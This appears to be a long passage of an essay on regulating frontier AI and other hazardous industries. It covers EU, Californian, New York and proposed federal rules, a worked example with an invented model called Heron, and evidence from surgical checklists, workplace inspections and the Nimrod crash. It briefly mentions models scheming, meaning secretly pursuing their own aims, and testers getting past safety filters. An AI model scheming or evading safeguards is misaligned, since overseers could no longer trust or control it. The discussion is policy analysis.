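Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Under the risk management duty, it must look for foreseeable harms, such as ranking qualified women too low. It has to test the software against measures and thresholds it chose beforehand, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company records these choices in the technical file, so an inspector can see where it drew its line, which is the perceived boundary. But the Act sets no maximum gap between men and women to compare that line with, although discrimination law still applies.

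The human oversight duty comes closest to requiring a safe result, but nobody can measure "effective" oversight the way they can measure mercury from a chimney. The duty does contain one firm action rule. When a system remotely identifies someone by their face or other biometric data, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

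For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Only the biometric systems on the list can require an outside body. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product, which may involve an outside body. The provider also makes the first decision about whether the duties apply. If it concludes that a listed system poses no significant risk of harm, it can treat the system as not high-risk, as long as it documents that assessment and registers the system.

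The EU AI Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk systems, but not for frontier models as such. If a company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model, the tool needs an assessment and the model does not. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which the EU's code of practice sets out in more detail. Like California's SB 53, these duties leave developers to set many of their own limits.

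Providers don't have to meet the high-risk duties yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

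The legislators postponed the duties mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A provider that follows the official standards will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The standards would turn general duties into more specific instructions, which is much of what Hopkins recommended. According to the European Union, their delay was one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. That supports Hopkins's view that people need more than a general instruction to manage risk. It also supports Rasmussen's complaint about the speed of rule-making, since the Act entered into force in August 2024 and the detail was still missing two years later.

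### The prohibited practices

The Act's clearest boundaries are in its list of prohibited practices. The original eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. They include building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, and using AI to infer the emotions of workers or students, except for medical or safety reasons. A manager offered software that rates employees' moods from their webcams doesn't need a risk assessment to know that using it is illegal and that documentation wouldn't change that.

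The 2026 amendments added two prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. An app whose purpose is to undress people in photographs clearly falls under these prohibitions.

The ban is less clear for a general image generator. It also covers systems that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the amendments' preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Here the ban works like a goal rule. The provider has to decide how many failures in a million attempts would be too many, much as OpenAI has to decide when it has "sufficiently minimized" a risk.

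All ten prohibitions concern particular uses or outputs. None limits how capable a model may become or how much help it may give someone making a biological weapon. Legislators could write a clear ban on mood-rating software because they knew what it did and had decided they didn't want it. To write an equally clear ban on dangerous capability, they would first have to know which test result shows that a model is dangerous.

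### When a rule is a visible boundary

Rasmussen wanted decision makers to see where safe operation ends, in a form that relates to the choices they make. Supporters of firm rules can reply that a rule can meet this goal. The rule about checking a ferry's bow doors gives the captain a limit that is easy to see. The captain doesn't need a risk index or a view of what every other department has decided, because the people who wrote the rule have already done the analysis.

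This reply works for the ferry because the danger of open doors is well understood and won't change by next year. It worked badly at Texas City, where the 350-foot figure was easy to read but wrong, and the document behind it was about five years overdue for revision. The completed paperwork also gave a manager a reason to dismiss an accurate warning. People who mistake a badly placed limit for the real boundary may stop looking for the real one.

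A rule can also mark one danger accurately but omit others nearby. Webb cites Hopkins's work on coal mines in New South Wales, where inspectors forbade miners to stand under unsupported roofs. Miners routinely broke the rule because following it exposed them to coal falling from the side walls and to moving vehicles, which they judged more dangerous.

In frontier AI, the reply holds for many precautions. A developer can see whether it has finished a required test, or whether anyone outside a named group can copy a model's weights. These limits are worth having, but they don't show how large the margin is. A cap on the computing power used in training would also be easy to check, but computing power is only a proxy for danger, and better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount. Like the 350-foot rule, the cap would need regular revision by people who understood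 why they had chosen the number.

An engineer can cite a firm law to resist a manager, but legislators also face pressure to loosen the law. The amendments that added two prohibitions to the Act also weakened its duty on AI literacy, partly because of the burden on smaller companies. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, not guarantee it.

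Hopkins supported process rules, such as a duty to submit a safety case, as well as action rules. In remarks that Understanding Society quotes, he praised the safety case regimes of Britain and Norway as the best practice in the world. He added that regulators need enough skill and money to match the best minds in industry when they discuss a company's plans for managing risk.

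## The case for laws that make developers set their own limits

In the safety case regimes that Hopkins praised, a company argues that its plant is safe enough, and the regulator decides whether the argument is good. European and American legislators have tried a similar division of work for frontier AI. Their laws require a developer to say where unacceptable risk begins, measure its models against that point and show its reasoning, but they mostly let the developer choose the point.

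Supporters of this middle position can agree with Rasmussen that outsiders write poor instructions for work that changes every few months, and with Hopkins that people under pressure need a limit set in advance. These laws require the developer to set that limit itself, in a document that a regulator can read. In the terms of Rasmussen's diagram, the developer has to put its perceived boundary in writing.

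### Regulating how a company plans

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named the general approach in *Management-Based Regulation*. Under management-based regulation, a government intervenes at the planning stage. It requires managers to look for hazards and write their own rules for controlling them, rather than imposing an action rule or a goal rule.

One of their examples is American food safety. Meat inspectors had long inspected carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued regulations that required meat and poultry processors to identify the points in production where they could control a hazard, and to set a limit for each. A plant that cooks hams, for instance, might choose a minimum cooking temperature, decide how often to check it, and plan what to do with a batch that falls short. The regulations don't specify the temperature,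 and the plant doesn't need approval for its plan. But inspectors can read its records and take their own samples, and the company breaks the law if it ships contaminated meat.

Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to work best where the government can't easily measure results and where companies or their technology vary too much for one prescribed method. Frontier AI fits both conditions. Catastrophes are too rare for the government to measure safety by counting them, and developers change their methods with each model. A duty to plan can also make managers look for dangers they would otherwise ignore because the search costs more than they expect to gain from it.

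But a company can make a plan and not carry it out. A Massachusetts law, for example, required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to follow the plans. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms probably won't carry out costly plans unless the regulator finds a way to make them take the public's interests into account.

Under the food rules, outsiders can also show that a company chose a bad limit, because independent scientists know what temperature kills salmonella and an inspector can test the ham. Frontier AI has no equivalent test for the chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic.

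### Principles first, rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) developed a version of this approach for frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules*. They recommend that legislators begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks "to an acceptable level", and write specific rules only where they already know what to require. One such rule could list the information developers must report about their models.

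The proposal combines principles with close oversight. Regulators would have the power to demand information and correct bad practices, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices. Independent organisations would test models and check whether companies were following their own safety policies. Governments would urgently hire people who could judge the results. As good practices emerged and regulators gained expertise, the regime would probably rely more on rules.

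The proposal rests on seven assumptions:

1. Nobody understands the risks of frontier AI well, and the risks change quickly.
2. Many safety practices are new, so it is often unclear which ones would work best.
3. Developers are best placed to improve those practices, because they employ many of the leading researchers and can give them full access to models.
4. Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
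5. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
6. Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
7. Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires, because they are few and rich.

Schuett and colleagues accept that a regime with more rules might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong. They also concede that the fourth supports either side, because a company with bad incentives may interpret a principle in its own favour or find a way around a rule.

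In late 2026 the sixth assumption most needs testing, because the rest of the proposal depends on it. If regulators can't tell a good safety assessment from a bad one, developers can decide for themselves what counts as "an acceptable level". The experts who led the drafting of the European Union's safety rules for frontier models expressed doubts on this point in a statement released with the final text. They called for the safety unit of the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, to grow to 100 staff, and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. A fair test would be whether the office has since hired such people and whether it has ever made a developer redo an assessment.

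The seventh assumption also needs testing. The same experts expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. But the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed that threshold within a few years. A small company with such a model will find vague duties harder to handle than Google does.

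The second assumption has probably weakened since 2024, because regulators can now compare the safety frameworks that METR surveyed. But a published practice may still be bad.

### The EU code, step by step

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, sets out what signatories must do. An invented model called Heron shows how these steps fit together.

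Heron's developer first writes a framework, the code's version of a safety framework. It describes how the company will assess risks, what level of risk it will accept and why, and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. It must also include a forecast of when the company will have a model more dangerous than any it has built. The developer must adopt the framework at least two weeks before putting Heron on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it.

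The developer then identifies the risks. It can't leave out a subject because it thinks the danger is remote, since the chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The developer must also search for other risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it tests the model, works out how harm could happen, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate."

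For each of the four named risks, the framework must divide the danger into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must require more capability than the current model has, so that the developer always sets a limit before a model reaches it. Suppose Heron's developer uses a test of 100 laboratory problems that someone making a biological weapon would have to solve. It sets tier 1 at 30 correct answers, tier 2 at 60 and tier 3 at 85. At tier 1 it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. At tier 2 it also runs filters on every conversation.

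Heron solves 53 problems, which would put it in tier 1 without a safety margin. The chapter requires a margin because the testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, the model may improve after the test, and attackers may get past the safeguards. The developer's framework sets the margin at 10 problems, so the developer treats Heron as if it had solved 63 and places it in tier 2.

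The developer may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. By its own criteria, they aren't acceptable with refusal training alone, so it has to hold Heron back, add the filters and assess the risks again. This time testers get past the filters in 2 of 500 attempts. The chapter doesn't specify how many is too many, and the developer decides that 2 is acceptable.

Hopkins worried about safety staff who answer to commercial managers, and the chapter partly addresses this. It presumes that a company has divided responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or products.

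The developer then explains in the model report, in detail, why it considers Heron's risks acceptable, how large its safety margin is, and what would make the explanation fail. It would fail if someone found a reliable way around the filters or stole the model's weights, because a stolen copy runs without the filters. The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can see more than the scores.

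The AI Office receives the report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith and has already received an interim version. The chapter does not require the office to approve Heron before release, although the Act gives the European Commission power to restrict or withdraw a model.

Suppose thieves copy Heron's weights three months later. The developer must report a serious security breach within five days of learning of it. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The theft has also undermined the explanation in the model report, so the developer must revise it.

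These steps address much of Rasmussen's complaint about risk analyses that companies file once and forget. The developer has to list the conditions its argument depends on, watch for changes, and update the argument when a condition no longer holds. It must also send the AI Office a new report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The chapter regulates the form of the limit much more tightly than where the developer sets it. If the developer had set tier 2 at 80 problems, Heron would have stayed in tier 1 and gone on sale without filters. The AI Office could object that the developer had justified the number badly, but it has no number of its own.

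Another provision could even allow drift, because it permits reasoning similar to that of NASA's engineers before Challenger. A developer has lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model that hasn't gone through the full assessment can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the chapter came out, and if the developer knows it well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

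### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are shorter and leave more to the developer. Congress is considering a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), that would replace much of both laws. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
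| Catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Largely California's wording, after amendments; legislators first chose 100 people | California's figures, with a wider range of incidents |
| Who chooses the thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, within minimum requirements from a federal official |
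| Largest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for breaking an emergency order |
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Not enacted |

In California, an incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime. The federal bill adds help with cyber weapons.

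Under SB 53, Heron's developer would have to publish a framework with the thresholds it uses to recognise a catastrophic capability, and a report on Heron when it released the model. It would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. New York's law allows 72 hours to report a safety incident.

SB 53 does not require a safety margin, as the EU does. It requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so if the framework of Heron's developer calls for filters at a score of 60 problems, releasing Heron without them after it scores 63 would break the law. A developer whose framework did not call for filters at that score could lawfully release the same model without them.

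The definition of catastrophic risk identifies which disasters the developer should consider, but it too does not specify how likely such a disaster must be to make the model unacceptable. One developer could accept a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 1,000,000, and both could comply.

The FRONTIER Act does contain a test of acceptability. Risk mitigation is good enough if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is a goal rule, and the risk it allows rises with the benefits. Suppose a model could cause an accident that kills 1,000 people. Counting only lives, if people expect the model to save 10 lives a year, its benefits outweigh the risk as long as the yearly chance of the accident is below 1%. If a better version would save 200 lives a year, the test allows a chance of almost 20%. An assessor could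 give catastrophes extra weight, but the definition doesn't require it.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office, the largest companies would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge continuously whether they meet the test. Every large developer would also need a yearly audit of whether it follows its framework. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend its development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding.

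So the bill would give the developer's limit an outside check that SB 53 lacks, but it has weaknesses too. Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, which could make verifiers reluctant to displease them. The bill tries to limit this by licensing only verifiers independent of the AI industry and revoking their licences if models they approved turn out to be inadequately safe, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that figure but not lower it as training methods improve.

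The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A June draft by Obernolte and Trahan had proposed overriding state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the frameworks it requires would be due at least a year later.

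Other members of Congress want to go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. In November three House members announced an outline for a broader law in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

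### Requiring a safety case

A developer could meet each of these duties without explaining how, together, they make its model safe. A safety case would require that explanation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed borrowing the method from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and Schuett and colleagues suggested that the law might require a safety case before a developer deploys a new frontier system. The EU's model report already includes some parts of a safety case, since developers must use it to justify their decision to proceed and explain when that justification would fail.

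Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. British nuclear regulation introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers in established industries start writing them when they start designing. Most of the AI proposals focus on release, when developers would argue that a finished model is safe because tests have found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

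For Heron, a case written at release would report the score of 53 and the performance of the filters. A case written the way Feakins and colleagues recommend would begin before training, when the developer could still remove material about dangerous pathogens from the data. It would record why the developer couldn't remove everything, how far refusal training reduced the remaining danger, and why the developer still needed filters. It would also record any new problem a safeguard created. For example, training a model on people's preferences can make it refuse dangerous requests but also flatter its users.

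After release, staff would keep revising the argument until the company retired the model. This is meant to prevent "paper safety", in which a safety case serves only to justify what a company has already decided to do, as happened with Britain's Nimrod military aircraft. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases worsen people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case mostly involves collecting evidence about risk during development. This only partly answers the objection, because a team told to argue that a model is safe still has a reason to look harder for evidence that supports that conclusion.

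Feakins and colleagues reject a proposal from some AI researchers to turn successful safety case arguments into fixed standards, because they value safety cases for being specific to one system and open to revision. But they do want industry standards for particular hazards, like those that carmakers use. Regulators could follow both pieces of advice by, for instance, fixing how developers must run a certain test while still requiring a new argument about what the result means for each model.

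A good safety case still leaves some risk that someone has to accept. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer may accept the remaining risk. If a 1% rate in tests held in real use, a model that carried out a million tasks would scheme in 10,000 of them.

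British practice is to reduce a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues think this principle can help even where a model has a tiny chance of causing human extinction, a harm so large that it seems infinite. It is hard to see how, because if the harm counts as infinite, no effort to make it less likely would be grossly disproportionate. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give the catastrophe before anyone can use the principle to decide how much effort is enough.

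### Whose tolerance counts

The main objection to leaving that decision with the developer is that other people bear most of the risk. This objection would hold even if the developer were honest and measured everything perfectly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites work on why authorities, not industry, need to define how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose that delaying a model would cost its developer $500 million and would remove the chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. If society bore all the costs, the delay would be worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster was above 1 in 2,000:

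$500 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.05%

But the developer can't lose more than it owns. If the whole company is worth $50 billion, the delay pays for itself only when the chance is above 1 in 100:

$500 million ÷ $50 billion = 1%

A developer that cared only about its own losses would tolerate 20 times as much risk as the public should. Real developers have other motives too, but they still have an incentive to tolerate more risk than the public should.

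Supporters can reply that a limit fixed in advance at least stays in place when the pressure to loosen it is greatest. When Heron's developer chose a margin of 10 problems, it didn't know that Heron would solve 53. Once the score is known, a manager can see that a margin of 5 would give 58, keep the model in tier 1 and save the cost of the filters. If the margin is already written down, the manager has to get the framework changed, rather than just win an argument about how cautious to be.

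The laws make such a change visible but don't prevent it. An EU signatory can update its framework at any time if it records what it changed and why, and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. In California, a developer has 30 days after a significant change to publish it with a justification, and the FRONTIER Act sets the same deadline. A company could loosen a limit, release the model and explain the change afterwards. Legislators could strengthen the laws by requiring developers to wait, say, six months before applying a loosened limit to any model. Neither the EU chapter nor SB 53 includes such a delay.

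Fixing a limit early also doesn't correct one that was too loose from the start. A developer usually has some idea of what its next model will be able to do, and the EU chapter requires it to forecast when it will pass the highest tier it has reached so far. It can use that forecast to set the next tier where it won't constrain the developer soon.

Regulators can partly guard against this by comparing companies. If most developers require filters at around 60 problems and one waits until 80, the AI Office can ask that company what justifies its higher limit. After a few years of such comparisons, the office might know enough to set the number itself, which is the path from principles to rules that Schuett and colleagues had in mind. The comparison works only if the companies run similar tests, and it won't reveal a limit that all of them have set too high.

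## Whether compliance duties make people safer: evidence from medicine and industry

A law that requires developers to write down their risk limits and report on their models improves safety only if complying changes how people work. Nobody can yet measure that effect for frontier AI, but hospitals, factories and armed forces have had similar duties for decades, and researchers have measured some of the deaths, injuries and pollution that occurred under those duties.

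### The surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization published a safety checklist for surgery. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation, any allergies and the risk of heavy bleeding. Most items are action rules, and the team follows them shortly before the danger they guard against.

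Alex Haynes and colleagues tested a 19-item version of the surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. They compared about 3,700 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with about 4,000 operated on afterwards. The share who died or had another major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, according to *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams*. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* reports that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

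The 2009 study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before, so it could not separate the checklist's effect from any other improvements in care during those months, or from any extra care staff took because researchers were recording results. The effect also varied widely. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, reports that complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5% in the Philippines and from 12.4% to 8.0% in England, where the change in deaths could have been due to chance.

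Britain and Canada soon made checklists compulsory, according to *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues published a study of hospitals across Ontario, comparing 109,341 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist with 106,360 afterwards, as reported in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* gives this as a relative fall of 8.5%, which was not statistically significant. The checklist may still have had a small benefit. But if it had halved deaths, as the eight-hospital study suggested, Ontario would have had nearly 400 fewer in the second period, a difference Urbach's team would almost certainly have detected.

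Ontario may have had less room to improve. Its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it, though the mix of operations differed. The eight-hospital study may also have overstated the benefit. Lucian Leape, an American researcher on patient safety, thought it more likely that many Ontario teams hadn't really used the checklist. Persuading busy surgeons to stop and talk takes much longer than making a checklist compulsory. Urbach's team couldn't test this explanation because nobody had watched the operations.

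Later studies haven't resolved the disagreement. A European study of 45,591 patients, which the review of 25 studies includes, found no clear relationship between checklist use and deaths within individual countries. At a Brazilian heart hospital, mortality was 62% lower when teams used the checklist. But the researchers looked back at past cases, and a team rushing to save a dying patient may well skip the checklist, so some of the difference could reflect how sick the patients already were.

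### Recorded checks and spoken checks

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) analysed video and sound from 45 gynaecological operations in one Copenhagen operating room to see how teams used the checklist. The hospital's version had 28 items, which a nurse ticked off on a computer. The researchers counted an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the right time.

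By that standard the teams completed 47% of the items, or about 13 of the 28. The patients' records showed 89% as completed, or about 25. The teams carried out the final set of checks in 36 operations, but the records showed it as done in 42, so at least six records were false. The eight items due before the first cut typically took about 40 seconds.

Staff may have checked some of the missing items silently, which the researchers couldn't count. The sample also comes from a single room, where staff had agreed to the recording. But people probably follow the checklist more carefully when they know a camera is running, so the gap may be wider elsewhere.

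Belgian researchers found a similar gap in 212 operations on blood vessels. Teams with more experienced surgeons were less likely to complete the checklist, and the researchers suspected that habit had reduced it to an administrative formality. In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on that work, Turley and Brindle (2026) point out that ordinary audits are flawed because the person who reports whether the team used the checklist belongs to the team and may be under pressure to report good results.

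This evidence makes Leape's explanation more plausible, although it doesn't show what Ontario's teams did a decade earlier. It also means that a high recorded rate of compliance is weak evidence that people did the checks.

### Inspectors who visit the workplace

The best evidence that enforced rules can make people safer comes from California. Between 1996 and 2006 the state's workplace safety agency randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. The economist David Levine and two colleagues compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited. Levine's testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), reports that inspected firms went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries and that the cost of their injury claims fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years. The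 researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, wages or sales, or put firms out of business.

They took their injury figures from insurance claims because an inspection can distort a company's own injury log. Inspectors often find the log incomplete and make the company keep it properly, so recorded injuries can rise even while the workplace becomes safer. In the late 1980s, after the federal safety agency fined a few very large manufacturing plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, reported injury rates at plants of that size more than doubled.

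The agency chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the full list it had drawn from, so they had to build a comparison group themselves by matching firms on industry, region and size. For that reason, the US Department of Labor, in a review, rated the evidence as moderate instead of treating the study as a true randomised trial.

Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises a later, larger test by Levine and the same colleagues, this time with a proper lottery. The test covered 13,251 American workplaces with high injury rates. Over about four years, workplaces the federal agency picked for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those it did not pick. If inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so the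 result is suggestive rather than firm.

The federal figure may be too low. Inspectors visited only about 80% of the workplaces picked by the lottery, and within three years they also visited 24% of those not picked, which made the two groups more alike. Some of the injury data came from the agency's own records, which might have the problem that Levine had avoided in California. Still, the larger sample and the real lottery make a modest effect more likely than a 9% one. The inspections cost the agency about $3,400 each and prevented an estimated 0.8 serious injuries each, so they would be a cheap way to prevent injuries even if their effect is modest.

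These results are evidence against dismissing compliance duties altogether. Levine argues that if most safety rules did little good, enforcing them would do little good either. But the studies can't show which rules helped. Inspectors may also have improved safety by giving advice or by making managers more aware of danger, as Rasmussen wanted them to be. And the researchers counted the kinds of injuries that happen every year in a dangerous industry, but a refinery can have fewer falls and cuts without becoming less likely to explode.

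### Written programmes and pollution plans

Since 1991 California has also required employers to have a written programme for preventing injuries, with procedures for finding hazards, correcting them and training staff. This process rule is much closer to the duties in AI law than a rule about guard rails. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, evaluated it using the state's inspection and injury records. According to Safety+Health's *California’s IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers*, injury rates fell by at least 20% in the two years after inspectors cited a firm for breaking one of the programme's specific safety provisions.

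But inspectors issued such citations in only 5% of inspections, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the rule had made the state as a whole safer. They suggested that the rule had limited impact because inspectors often checked only that the employer had a written programme. They urged inspectors to examine the programmes in more depth.

Part of the improvement behind the 20% figure could be a return to normal injury rates, because inspectors didn't choose at random which firms to cite. They often visit after an accident, and Levine points out that injury rates tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone inspects.

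A voluntary programme in Pennsylvania, in which firms set up certified safety committees, had a similar result. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2008) found that injuries fell no faster at participating firms than at others. Among participants, injuries fell further at firms that complied well than at those that complied poorly. The committees may have worked where people took them seriously, but firms that comply well probably also look after safety better in other ways.

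Pollution planning has a better record, despite Coglianese and Lazer's warning that firms might ignore their own plans. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied the management-based laws on toxic chemicals that 14 American states adopted in the 1990s. Using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, Bennear compared changes at plants under these laws with changes elsewhere. Plants that had to plan made larger cuts in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released, and were more likely to change their processes to produce less pollution. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study, also reports strong evidence that pollution-prevention programmes can affect toxic releases.

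So a duty to plan can change what companies do even when the government fixes neither the method nor the result. Some doubts remain because states didn't adopt the laws at random, and the states that adopted them may have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways. The plants also reported their own releases. Total weight is a crude measure of danger, since a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another.

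Planning may also benefit a chemical plant more readily than a frontier developer. Using less solvent saves a plant money, so a manager who is forced to look for reductions may find savings. Filtering a model's conversations costs money and may annoy customers, so a developer that discovers it needs a filter has less incentive to add one.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers and officials had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet about eighteen months earlier. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to investigate, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

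On paper, the process behind the safety case was thorough. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn it up with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a later speech to nuclear engineers, described what had gone wrong. The people responsible signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session, with 40% of its risks still not properly dealt with. One of those risks destroyed the aircraft. Fuel could reach pipes at 400 degrees in a compartment with no fire suppression system, and the safety case did not address the missing system. The staff at the Nimrod's home base knew best how crews flew and maintained the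 aircraft, but none of them had helped to write the safety case and very few knew it existed.

Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. This assumption turned the safety case into a "tick-box" exercise, according to the findings quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused a disaster, so people had come to treat them as normal. Rasmussen's account of how layered defences hide decay explains why 30 years of flights were such poor evidence of safety. The safety case was the first good opportunity in a long time to look for this hidden decay, and Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

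The safety case may have done harm as well as failing to help, because it certified the aircraft as safe and so gave people a reason to stop looking for hazards. Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" in this way. He also found that the cuts had weakened the system around them. The relevant part of the ministry was trying to reduce its costs by 20% in five years, and *The Nimrod Review* concludes that this distracted people from airworthiness.

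A single crash can show how a safety case fails, but not how often such failures happen. If a safety case leads an engineer to move a pipe and this prevents a fire, there is no accident to investigate. Haddon-Cave did find that the problem went beyond the Nimrod. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether a railway company's safety case was adequate.

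He called safety cases invaluable when people used them properly, and he recommended keeping them as short "risk cases", written in-house with a major role for front-line staff. He wanted the new name to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety, which partly answers Greenblatt's objection to AI safety cases.

### Safety work and the safety of work

Sidney Dekker, who described pilots as caught in a double bind between procedure and judgement, has also criticised the growth of safety paperwork. Dekker (2014), in *Employees*, cites a count in which safety statutes doubled between 1974 and 2008, while the regulations interpreting and applying them increased a hundredfold. Aviation authorities were adding over 200 rules, policies and guidance documents a year and never removed the old ones, although the accident rate had stopped falling. In 2008, two years before the Macondo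 blowout, BP warned that it had too many risk processes to manage effectively.

Dekker accepts that regulation and standardisation brought "great safety dividends" during the twentieth century, but he objects to adding more once each addition improves safety less. Like Le Coze, he attributes some of the growth in rules to contracts between companies, and he adds that monitoring technology has made the data easier to collect.

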